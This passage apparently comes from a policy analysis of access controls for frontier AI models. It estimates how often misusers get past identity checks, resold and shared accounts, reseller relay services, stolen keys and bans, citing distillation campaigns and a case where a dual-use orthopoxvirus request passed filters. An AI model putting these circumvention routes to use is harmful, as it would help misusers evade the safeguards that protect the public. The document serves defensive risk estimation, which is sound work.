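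Other guesses matter little when deciding whether to open the API but a lot when judging a trusted-access programme. Anterola and colleagues assume that a Mythos-level model barely helps with the most sophisticated attacks, so their top two tiers add only $0.25 billion under an open API. If the extra attacks in those tiers succeeded as often as existing ones do, the open-API total would rise by about 5%, from $67.9 billion to $71.3 billion. The trusted-access total would rise by more than half, from $0.32 billion to about $0.49 billion, because trusted access is worst at keeping out those attackers.

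The results of Commey's model depend heavily on what the analyst considers possible. The model has 13 uncertain inputs, and Commey computed the best policy for 2,048 combinations of them. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of the combinations, but this fell to 7.7% with narrower ranges for the inputs and rose to 32.3% with wider ones. The finding about which inputs most affect the result is more stable. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse was lowest and in 38.2% where it was highest, a much larger difference than for how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes.

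Evidence from trials can also improve the guesses. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters who saw the results and each other's estimates converged on a notably narrower range for biological risk, and most lowered their forecasts slightly. A trial like this helps estimate only one term of the equation, the added chance of success.

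Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. For access restrictions, the best use of an early estimate is to decide what to measure next. In the example with 990 opportunists and ten skilled criminals, if the true pass-through rate for opportunists is 2% instead of 1%, the share of risk removed changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the true rate for skilled criminals is 90% instead of 80%, the share falls from 27% to 18%. A company with money for one study should therefore test its identity check against skilled impostors.

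## Estimating how many impostors pass an identity check

An identity check can fail by accepting a false identity, such as a forged passport or a genuine passport that belongs to someone else. It can also let in a misuser who gives their real identity but lies about their purpose or will hand the account to another person. Better software makes false identities harder to use, but even a flawless check would approve a misuser who showed their own passport.

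### What a document and a selfie can establish

A remote check has three steps, according to *Identity Verification* (2026), testimony by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Resolution establishes which person the applicant claims to be, for example which of the thousands of John Smiths in official records. Validation tests whether the document is genuine and its details are current. Verification compares the applicant with the document, usually by matching a selfie to the document's photo.

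All three steps concern only who the applicant is, so a person who verifies honestly and then gives the account to someone else will pass the check. The resale of verified accounts needs a separate estimate.

The share of misusers who pass therefore depends on what they do when a company asks them to verify. Let $t$ be the share who show true documents, either their own or a willing helper's, and $f$ the share who try a false identity. The rest give up. If the check wrongly rejects a share $r$ of true documents and accepts a share $p$ of false identities, the share who pass is:

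$$q_{\text{check}} = t(1 - r) + f p$$

Suppose that of 100 misusers, 30 show true documents, 30 try false identities and 40 give up. If $r$ is 3% and $p$ is 5%, on average 29.1 pass with true documents and 1.5 with false ones, a total of 30.6. Doubling $p$ to 10% raises the total only to 32.1. If instead nobody showed true documents and 60 people tried false identities, the same doubling would raise the total from three to six.

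A company should therefore get a rough figure for $t$ before it pays for a precise measurement of $p$. It could randomly sample the verified accounts it has banned for serious misuse and investigate whether the name on each was real and belonged to the actual user. The sample would leave out misusers the company never caught, so it would overstate $t$ if people with false names are better at staying hidden.

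### Error rates of document and face checks

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login and identity standards, defines the two error rates for documents in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026). The false accept rate is the share of checks on forged, altered or counterfeit documents that confirm the document as genuine. The false reject rate is the share of genuine, truthfully presented documents that the system rejects.

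The best public measurements come from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial systems at a facility in Maryland. Microblink, the vendor with the best document result, reports in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* that the document tests used more than 2,000 genuine IDs from 23 US states and Washington, DC, and thousands of fraudulent ones. Mobile ID World reports in *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* that 1,632 volunteers took part in the face-matching tests, using three models of phone. DHS also tested liveness detection, which judges whether a live person or an imitation is in front of the camera. The table shows how many systems met DHS's minimum standard for keeping impostors out and lists one strong performer for each part.

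| Part of the check | Systems that met DHS's minimum | Strong system: attacks accepted | Same system: honest users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 2 of 7 | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Face match | 7 of 16 (against look-alikes) | under 0.01% | under 0.08% |
| Liveness | 4 of 18 | 1.7% | under 0.5% |

Document checking is the weakest part of an identity check. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that the system that rejected the fewest genuine documents (0.6%) accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was at least three times as likely to approve a fake as a real ID. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a check is secure.

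Face matching works much better, but its error rate depends on who the impostors are. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the real holder. Paravision, one of the best vendors, had 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons overall. Shufti, also among the best, had 50 in 250,000 comparisons of similar pairs, or 0.02%. Because real impostors are not random strangers, an estimate should start from the rate for demographically similar pairs.

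Liveness detection results vary just as widely. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one of the 12 systems that need no action from the user met the minimum requirement for stopping attacks. Three of the six systems that ask the user to do something met it. One of those three let no attacks through but rejected about 6% of honest users.

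For any one kind of impostor, the pass rate is close to the acceptance rate of whichever check has to stop them. A forged document mainly tests the document check, while a genuine document used by someone else mainly tests the face match and liveness detection. Based on the DHS figures, the pass rate for a forged document is roughly 1% to 14% per attempt, depending on the vendor. Multiplying the three acceptance rates in the table gives about one in 67 million, which is not a useful estimate because the checks face different impostors.

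The average false accept rate can also be low when a system is weak against one type of fake. FIDO Alliance groups fakes into "species", each made by a common production method. A system that stops every fake from nine species and half of those from a tenth has an average false accept rate of 5% if the test uses equal numbers of each. Opportunists may do no better than that average. A group with time to learn which species works will pass on half its attempts, so the rate for the worst species is the safer input for skilled actor types.

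These figures only partly apply to an AI company, because DHS used US state IDs, whereas Anthropic accepts passports and other photo IDs from most countries. Biometric Update reported that in an earlier DHS round with 12 document systems, performance varied with the issuing state and the phone. Performance may therefore vary at least as much between countries. DHS also anonymised the vendors, so a company cannot look up the rate for Persona, the firm that Anthropic and OpenAI use. It would have to ask Persona for comparable test results or measure the rate itself.

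GAO testified about suspected fraudulent accounts on Login.gov, the US government's shared login service. These accounts had passed the service's checks at a level where the evidence may include a passport or driving licence and a selfie. The service's anti-fraud team investigated all of them and found indicators of fraud. But the testimony doesn't give the number of such accounts or the number of impostors who tried and failed, so we can't calculate a pass rate from it.

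### Undercover applications

Laboratory tests measure the software. Undercover applications measure the whole process, including staff, appeals and cases where nobody runs the check.

GAO investigators invented 20 people and applied in their names for subsidised health insurance on the federal marketplace (*Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, 2025). The marketplace approved all four applications for late 2024. For 2025 it approved 19 of 20, and GAO dropped the other after an insurance broker stopped responding. By September 2025 the marketplace had cancelled one of the 19. If the 20 applications were a random sample, the 95% interval for the approval rate would run from 75% to almost 100%, but GAO warns that the results cannot be generalised to everyone who enrolls.

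An AI company's check would probably not perform this badly, because the company can withhold access until the check is complete. A marketplace that wrongly turns someone away may leave a sick person uninsured, and in GAO's 2024 tests it granted cover while its requests for documents were still open. How the failures happened is more relevant than the rate. In 2024, both applicants who used the website failed the identity step at first, but the marketplace later cleared them based on documents. Nobody asked the two who applied through brokers for identity documents. An estimate for an AI company should count the final outcome after retries and appeals, and include misusers whom the company or its cloud partners never ask for identification.

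The closest parallel to vetting an organisation is the licensing of US companies to hold radioactive materials. In 2016, GAO applied for licences for three fictitious companies and obtained one (*Nuclear Security*). Six years later, GAO used counterfeit licences to try to order material from three vendors. Two vendors accepted the order. The third order failed because the licence was identified as fraudulent, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

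With only three attempts each, these tests can barely tell a good process from a bad one. The 95% interval for the pass rate is 1% to 91% in the 2016 test and 9% to 99% in the later one. They do show two places where vetting can fail. In 2016 a regulator misjudged an applicant, and in the later test vendors trusted a forged certificate. GAO (2022) recommended adding security features to the licences, and NRC reminded licence holders to verify a buyer's licence before transferring material. Anthropic accepts certificates and accreditations as proof for Red Team Access, so its pass rate for fake security firms will depend heavily on whether reviewers confirm each one with its issuer.

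The largest covert test covers firms that set up companies for customers. International rules against money laundering require that authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner, so these firms are supposed to collect proof of identity. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails from fictitious consultants to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality and asked which documents were needed. Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identity documents.

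In the first round, 8.7% of all emails, including those that got no answer, led to an offer that required no identity documents. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the rate was 10% in a second round in 2020–21, even though the rules had become stricter. A customer therefore needed about 11 approaches to find a willing firm in the first round and about ten in the second. The researchers treat the change cautiously because the pool of firms was different.

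The choice between 8.7% and 22% depends on why most firms stayed silent. The researchers sent the silent firms an innocuous enquiry, and the vast majority ignored that too, so their silence was mostly lack of interest. The 22% figure therefore better describes firms that want foreign customers. An AI company faces the same choice of denominator when applicants abandon the process halfway. The calculation should include would-be misusers who give up, because they were stopped, but not honest people who lose interest.

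The researchers also assigned customer profiles at random, which shows how well firms responded to warning signs. In the international sample, 8.7% of emails from customers in low-risk countries got an offer without documents. The figure was 8.9% for customers from highly corrupt countries who worked in government procurement, and 5.4% for customers whose details suggested terrorist financing. Even the terrorist-financing profile raised the average number of emails needed to get such an offer only from about 12 to about 18.

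This experiment measured whether firms asked for documents, and firms that asked might still have accepted forgeries. It is therefore weak evidence about a developer's own check, which one vendor runs to one standard. It is more relevant where a developer relies on other firms to identify customers, as when cloud companies or makers of other products sell access to its models. Written rules did not guarantee that firms asked, but in several countries that regulate these firms, they almost always did. People who want to misuse AI should find it harder to shop around for a provider with weak checks, since only a few companies offer the strongest models.

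Firms that make synthetic DNA have done no better. In a test overseen by the FBI, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered genetic material for the 1918 influenza virus. DC Journal reports that 36 of 38 providers shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belong to an industry screening consortium. So 24 of the 25 non-members also shipped it, and membership made no detectable difference. The University of Nebraska Medical Center dates these screening practices to October 2023.

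The DNA result is a poor guide to identity checks because many of these companies screen both the customer and the order, and the test does not separate the two. It is closer to a test of the filters that inspect requests to a model. But the result is still a reason not to treat membership of a screening scheme as proof that a firm screens well.

### Reading a black-market price as a cost

Account prices offer a quicker estimate than covert tests. If sellers compete, the price of an account that has passed a check will be close to what a specialist spends to obtain one, plus profit and some compensation for risk. The check then costs a buyer roughly the difference in price between a verified account and a similar unverified one.

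The available prices are low. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, cites an earlier black market connected with Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises. Scans from real people in Cambodia and Kenya sold there for under $30. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists asking prices from £5 to €300 for Google advertising accounts with elevated trust, and found a seller offering identity-verified TikTok accounts separately. None of these is the price of a passport-and-selfie check at an AI company, but they suggest that price would be tens or hundreds of dollars rather than tens of thousands.

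A sticker price leaves out purchases that turn out to be worthless and accounts that the provider later bans. If $P$ is the price, $s$ the share of purchases that fail and $k$ the number of working accounts a misuser needs in a year, the yearly cost is:

$$C = \frac{P}{1 - s} \times k$$

If half of all purchases fail and the misuser needs a new account every month, they would spend $720 a year at $30 per purchase and $7,200 at $300.

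The next step is to compare this cost with what each type of actor can spend. An opportunist who hesitates over a $20 subscription will not pay even $720. Clymer and colleagues' novice, who has less than $30,000, could pay $7,200, but that would take about a quarter of the budget or more. The cost is trivial for an intelligence service or for a criminal group that expects $2 million from one success. The price method therefore suggests that an identity check can exclude many opportunists but few well-funded groups.

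The number of people who can afford to buy their way in is only an upper limit on the number who will. If 60 of 100 opportunists could pay, but only 20 of those could find a seller and only half of those 20 were willing to deal with a criminal, ten would get through this way. Inconvenience and fear, which price lists don't measure, probably stop more opportunists than the price does.

Resale prices can also understate the cost of getting past an identity check. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Chinese customers pay unauthorised resellers 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude. This discount can't measure the cost of getting past the check, because that cost can't be negative. Qian describes other ways resellers make money, such as selling customers' data, and says that some secretly substitute a weaker model. The analyst needs the price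 of access that works, from a seller whose income comes from the sale itself.

A large market also spreads the cost of beating a check across many customers. Uren points out that students, developers, hobbyists and other ordinary paying users finance this trade, and expects it to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. If a new check costs sellers $100,000 to overcome and they have 10,000 customers, each customer, including the rare dangerous one, pays $10. The price in the week after a company introduces a check may therefore be much higher than the price six months later, so the company should keep sampling prices.

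Stricter tiers may have no advertised price. If nobody advertises an approved Red Team Access account, it could be because nobody can supply one, too few people want one, or such sales happen in private. The analyst should then use a covert test instead.

### Running a covert test

A covert test should measure one actor type against one access tier, with a fixed budget and deadline for each tester. It should record whether the tester ends up with usable access after any retries and appeals the company allows. Managers at the company and its verification vendor must authorise the test, but the reviewers should not know about it. Testers should use invented identities or those of people who have consented. The company can connect successful accounts to a harmless model, so that the test never grants the access the check is supposed to prevent. GAO likewise designed its 2022 purchases to keep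 the radioactive material under control throughout.

*Global Shell Games* has some useful design features. The researchers sent ordinary requests alongside suspicious ones, had two people classify each reply independently, and waited at least three months before approaching the same firm again, to avoid detection. For an AI company, honest applicants serve as the comparison group, and the share of them who are rejected gives the false rejection rate.

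Suppose testers make 60 attempts and none succeeds. If the true pass rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no passes in $n$ attempts is $(1 - p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no impostor passes in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on the pass rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 attempts, the exact limit is 4.9% and the approximation gives 5%. A check that stops all 60 attempts could therefore still let through one impostor in 20. To bring the limit down to 1%, a company needs about 300 attempts without a pass, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000.

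A combined estimate needs a central value as well as a limit. If none of 60 impostor attempts succeeds, zero is a bad central value because it implies that the check never fails. One simple convention adds one successful and one failed attempt to the record, which gives 1 in 62, or 1.6%. This can serve as the central value, with 5% as the high case. If three of the 60 attempts succeed instead, the observed rate is 5% and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%.

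Attempts are rarely independent, however. If six testers make ten attempts each, and each tester's attempts always succeed or fail together, the company has six observations instead of 60, and the limit is 39%. If the correlation between one tester's attempts is 0.5, the 60 attempts count as about 11 independent ones, and the limit is 24%. For the same total number of attempts, more testers making fewer attempts each give a much better measurement.

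These limits apply only to people like the testers. Paid testers obey the law, work to a deadline and may never have tried to fool an identity check before. An experienced criminal may have practised for years, and can use stolen documents and paid accomplices. If specialists judge that skilled impostors pass two to four times as often as the testers, the high case after 60 failures becomes 10% to 20%. Opportunists may pass less often than the testers, since they are likely to be less persistent. Both adjustments are judgements, so the analyst should state them separately from the measured result.

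### Honest applicants who fail

Identity checks also turn away honest people. Software scores each document or selfie, and the company sets the score needed to pass. Lowering the passing score lets through more honest applicants with worn documents or poor cameras, but usually more impostors too.

Two of the DHS document systems show how large the tradeoff between rejecting honest people and admitting impostors can be, although they are different products, not one product at two settings. Suppose that 100,000 honest people and 100 impostors with forged documents apply. At the error rates in the table, the strict system rejects 3,150 honest people and admits about one impostor, while the lenient one rejects 600 and admits about 14. The lenient system therefore rejects roughly 200 fewer honest people for each additional impostor it admits. If a rejection costs an honest person $30 in time and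 trouble, the strict system is worth using when the expected harm from admitting an impostor is more than about $5,900.

In this example, 97% of the people the strict system rejects are honest. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a company that banned everyone who failed would mostly ban honest users.

The burden on honest users also varies greatly by vendor and by person. Three of the 16 face-matching systems that DHS tested rejected more than half of honest users. For a couple of vendors, the software failed to extract the photo from the ID more often for some demographic groups than for others. Even a check built from the three strong systems in the table would reject up to about 3.7% of honest people on the first try if the errors were independent, mostly at the document step.

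Anthropic lets users retry, which reduces this burden but also helps impostors, as repeat applications do. If attempts were independent, three tries would raise an impostor's chance of passing from 0.88% to 2.6% against the strict system, and from 13.8% to 36% against the lenient one. But the same fake will often get the same result each time, so the true figures lie between the rates for one try and for three independent tries.

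Appeals to human staff can matter even more. Suppose all 3,150 honest people and 99 impostors whom the strict system rejects appeal, and reviewers approve 95% of the honest people and 10% of the impostors. Only about 160 honest people remain locked out, but about ten impostors get in on appeal, compared with the one who got past the software. The overall pass rate for impostors rises from 0.88% to nearly 11%.

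## Resold, shared and stolen accounts

An account may work for years after its holder passes an identity check. During that time the holder can sell or share the account, or a thief can steal its key, while the developer's records still list the person who passed the check. Developers forbid resale in their terms, but that does not deter someone who opened the account to sell it. The number of misusers who get in this way depends on how many such accounts exist, how long each one lasts and how quickly a user can replace it.

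### Who is behind the account

Much of the trade now involves relaying requests instead of handing over accounts. A reseller controls a pool of accounts, passes customers' requests to the developer and returns the answers. In China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude, users call these services transfer stations. The developer sees only the reseller's accounts, so the customers never face its identity check. Qian points out that this undermines two common safeguards, because monitoring cannot link a request to a person and suspending an account does not shut that person out.

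Pooling also mixes dangerous requests with ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single account that a reseller used to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

Some users do not know which model they are using. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its customers to Anthropic over ten days and presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's. One customer, who Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with China's armed forces, was analysing surveillance records of a single person. Counting only people who try to access Claude would miss users like this.

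Users can also simply share an account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes Chinese firms that bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers. An identity check on a shared subscription verifies at most one of its users.

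When an account or key is stolen, the customer who passed the identity check is a victim. Anthropic traced several break-ins to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. The intruders took one target's AI keys from its software suppliers, then used one of those keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A stricter identity check on the key's owner would not have prevented this.

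### How many accounts

Most published figures on illicit accounts come from distillation campaigns, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

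According to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, Anthropic described a larger campaign in a 10 June letter to two US senators. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of Alibaba's activity to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It also counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Some of the growth since February may reflect better detection.

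The table sets out the campaigns for which Anthropic has given both accounts and exchanges. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Campaign | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Weeks to months, up to February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | Unknown (about 670 in total) |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March to April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
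| Alibaba | 45 days, April to June | About 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | One day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people using them. Zhipu sent more than twice as many exchanges through 273 accounts as Moonshot sent through 5,380. These companies needed a large volume of exchanges, whereas a lone misuser might need one account for a week and would not stand out in these totals.

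All the counts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in them because it has urged the US government to penalise Chinese AI companies. It says it identified the companies behind the February campaigns from internet addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation by industry partners. In their September advisory, the US agencies name six companies and judge that the Chinese government probably knew, but they do not give their own count of accounts. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to questions when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had accused China-based entities of similar campaigns in April. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

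The dispute over who gave the orders matters less for estimating access than for trade policy. If Anthropic correctly identified the accounts as fraudulent, then someone was able to obtain thousands of them despite its restrictions.

### What buyers pay

According to Qian, resellers usually charge one yuan (about 14 cents at seven yuan to the dollar) for a dollar's worth of Claude use. A Chinese developer whom Anthropic excludes can therefore pay less than an American developer with authorized access.

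In May, Qian could not verify whether resellers were systematically selling records of their customers' conversations, which would help fund such low prices. Anthropic reported in September that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such records from data vendors. It also found that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' conversations. Some of the discount is therefore payment for customers' data and could shrink if that data lost its value.

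A US House committee report lists Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Peking University and Tsinghua University among the large customers of such services, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The committee also found vendors openly reselling accounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

Bans on individuals may have helped transfer stations grow. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Chinese users often say Anthropic suspended them without warning, and that transfer stations give start-ups and professionals steadier access than an account of their own.

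### From bans to time with access

Suppose that $S$ illicit accounts are working at any one time and that the company bans $B$ of them a day. If sellers replace what they lose, so that the stock stays steady, the average working life of an account is $L = S / B$. Let $R$ be the average time a user then goes without access before a replacement works. The share of time for which a determined user has access is:

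$$A = \frac{L}{L + R}$$

With 5,000 accounts and 250 bans a day, an account lasts 20 days on average. If replacing it takes two days, the user has access for 20 days out of every 22, or 91% of the time. Doubling the number of bans cuts the average life to ten days and the share of time with access to 83%. Doubling the replacement time to four days instead also cuts the share to 83%, because the share depends only on the ratio of account life $L$ to replacement time $R$.

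Detection shortens an account's working life $L$. Identity checks mainly lengthen the replacement time $R$, since a user or seller has to get past the check again after each ban. For the share to fall to 10%, $R$ must be nine times $L$. If replacement takes two days, the company would have to ban accounts after about five hours on average.

Services reportedly return quickly after a ban or shutdown. Qian says that sellers can set up a new service within hours of a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the networks behind it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

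There is much less evidence on how long accounts last. The stolen key that worked for three weeks is one case, and case studies leave out both the keys that a company blocks in the first hour and those it never finds. If we still assume that an account works for three weeks and takes between six hours and five days to replace, a determined user would have access 81% to 99% of the time.

The campaign totals do not show how long each account lasted. The 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. If every account had run at the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, it would have lasted little more than a day. If all 25,000 had been used lightly throughout the campaign, each would have lasted at least 45 days. Anthropic can estimate account lifetimes far more accurately because it has the dates on which it opened and banned every account.

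A company's ban records leave out the accounts it has not found, so it also needs to estimate how many it misses. Its investigators could buy access from 100 sellers and trace each purchase to an account on the company's servers. If its detection systems had already flagged 60 of these accounts, they catch about 60%, and 25,000 flagged accounts would imply about 42,000 in total. The true total is likely to be higher, because sellers who advertise openly are probably easier both to buy from and to detect.

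A reseller's customer can keep using a model for as long as the reseller operates, even if individual accounts are banned. Alibaba reached Claude mainly through two pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic now tries to trace a network of accounts to the organisation behind it and act against the whole network, which should interrupt access for longer.

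Customers can also use several resellers. If two were each available 91% of the time and failed independently, at least one would work more than 99% of the time. But resellers share suppliers, so one ban can interrupt several services at once. For example, some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. At least one of the two resellers would therefore be available between 91% and 99% of the time.

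The share $A$ is not a pass-through rate, because someone who has access 91% of the time has got in, and the gaps only slow them down. A project that needs $T$ days of use takes about $T / A$ calendar days, so 30 days of work takes 33 days at 91%, 36 days at 83% and 300 days at 10%. Clymer and colleagues' model adds this delay to account for bans.

Bans do almost nothing to prevent short tasks, which a user can finish even if the account lasts only a day. One customer of the reseller with a dozen clients used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's filters did not block it, because the work was dual-use and aimed at weakening the virus.

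### Bought access is often not the real thing

Buyers may not get the model the seller advertised. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested three of these services in depth, with eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each. Each model has a recognisable pattern of answers. In 11 of the 24 cases the pattern did not match the advertised model, and in another three it deviated substantially. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical examination benchmark through the official service and about 37% through each of the three unofficial ones.

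The sale of weaker models as genuine ones affects skilled and unskilled buyers differently. A skilled group can test what it bought and buy again if it is fake. At failure rates like those in the audit, it would need about two purchases for each genuine one, a minor expense at these prices. A novice may never notice, because Qian says that the difference shows only on complex tasks and that users have no clean way to prove it. A novice who unknowingly receives a weaker, freely available model gains nothing beyond the best substitute, and should count as kept out.

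Suppose an identity check turns away 100 opportunists, 20 of them look for a reseller, and half of those 20 get the real model. The pass-through rate for this route is then 10%. Of 100 organised criminals, 80 might look, and nearly all of those would eventually find a genuine seller, so the rate would be close to 80%. The audit supports only the assumption that half of the opportunists who look get the real model. The numbers who look for a reseller are invented, and they affect the result more than anything the audit measured.

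Zhang and colleagues audited only three of the 17 services, chosen partly for their popularity, and do not extend the results to the other 14. Qian's article describes the study as an audit of 17 services, which makes the evidence of swapping look broader than it is. The audit tested no Claude models, and a mismatch supports but does not prove that a seller swapped the model. In the wider survey, individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. A user who relies on one seller is therefore likely to face some interruptions that no AI company caused.

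Buyers also expose themselves to the reseller, who can read and keep every request. Qian reports warnings in China about fraud and blackmail using these records. A misuser who hides from Anthropic this way gives the reseller evidence of the misuse, which the reseller may sell.

### What the market shows about dangerous users

The bulk account figures mostly reflect people who want cheap programming help and companies that want training data. None of them is evidence that a terrorist has gained access to a model. Uren treats the distillation campaigns as an offshoot of this larger consumer trade, so one would expect tens of thousands of accounts even if nobody dangerous were buying. The trade also mostly supplies models that Anthropic sells to the public in other countries, and the public filters still apply.

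Those filters make a resold account less useful. Zhipu tried to extract security skills from Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model whose safeguards it judged weaker. A researcher outside the US who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Anthropic's weakest models because its filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical.

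Qian argues, to the contrary, that developers who get around a national block use much the same means a terrorist would need, and that a large commercial market keeps those means cheap and available. Anthropic's own cases provide some evidence for this. The covert platform for life scientists served virologists connected to both military and civilian institutions, and the orthopoxvirus application came through an ordinary bulk reseller. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

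These cases show that state-linked scientists use the grey market, which justifies a high pass-through rate for that type of actor on publicly sold models. The cases are much weaker evidence about lone attackers, because the scientists had colleagues, institutional money and in some cases a platform built for them, and someone planning a crime has more reason to fear a seller who keeps records.

The approved tiers are a separate market, with almost no evidence of resale. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. But the US agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, to train its Kimi K3 model. Companies that could obtain thousands of accounts thus seem to have left the approved tiers alone, either because access was too hard to get or because the public models were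 good enough.

That record is limited evidence because it covers the period up to August 2026, when only selected organisations could use Mythos models. Since October, individuals have been able to apply as well. In February, Anthropic had already tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it called the routes that fraudsters most often exploited to set up accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the US agencies also recommend stronger identity verification.

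In the approved tiers, theft is easier to quantify than resale. The stolen key that worked for three weeks would have expired within seven days under the limit on Defense Access keys. A thief who takes a key at a random point in its week gets 3.5 days of use on average. If finding another approved customer's key then takes 60 days, the thief has access about 5.5% of the time, compared with 81% to 99% in the earlier calculation. If thieves took 50 such keys a year, an average of about 0.5 would be working at any moment, compared with about three if each key lasted three weeks.

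Short-lived keys help less if the thief is still inside the customer's network, where the next key may be just as easy to copy. The thief then has access until somebody notices the break-in, so how long access lasts reflects the customer's security rather than Anthropic's checks.

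## Deciding whom to approve: misuse by vetted customers and the protection they add

An applicant who passes every check honestly can still misuse the access later, or lose it to someone who does. But they may use the model to fix flaws that criminals would otherwise have exploited. A company that judges its programme only by how few bad users it admits will therefore turn away some people who would have prevented more harm than they caused.

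For one more organisation, the expected added harm in a year is:

$$R = (s \times m + c) \times h$$

Here $s$ is the number of staff who get access, and $m$ is the yearly chance that any given one of them deliberately misuses it. The term $c$ is the yearly chance that an outsider gets in through the organisation, for instance with a stolen login. The term $h$ is the extra harm from one such case, compared with what the same person could do with the public model. Approval reduces harm overall if $B$, the harm the organisation's defenders prevent in a year because they have access, is larger than $R$.

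Suppose an organisation gets 75 seats. Each year, each person has a 0.05% chance of misusing the access, and there is a 1% chance that an outsider gets in. If each case costs its victims an extra $2 million, the added harm is $95,000 a year, of which $75,000 comes from the staff. With ten seats, the total falls to $30,000. Applicants who used a false identity should not be counted in $m$, because the pass-through rate for the identity check already includes them.

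The extra harm depends heavily on the access tier. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 on multistage attacks, 8% of attempts succeeded under Defense Access and 68% under Red Team Access. With no safeguards, which corresponds to Specialized Access, 67.6% succeeded, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). An analyst could set $h$ about eight times higher for Red Team Access than for Defense Access. Success rates under Red Team and Specialized Access were nearly identical, but the two tiers have different filters. Help Net Security reports that Red Team users still face real-time blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware, so measuring the difference would require a test that includes those actions.

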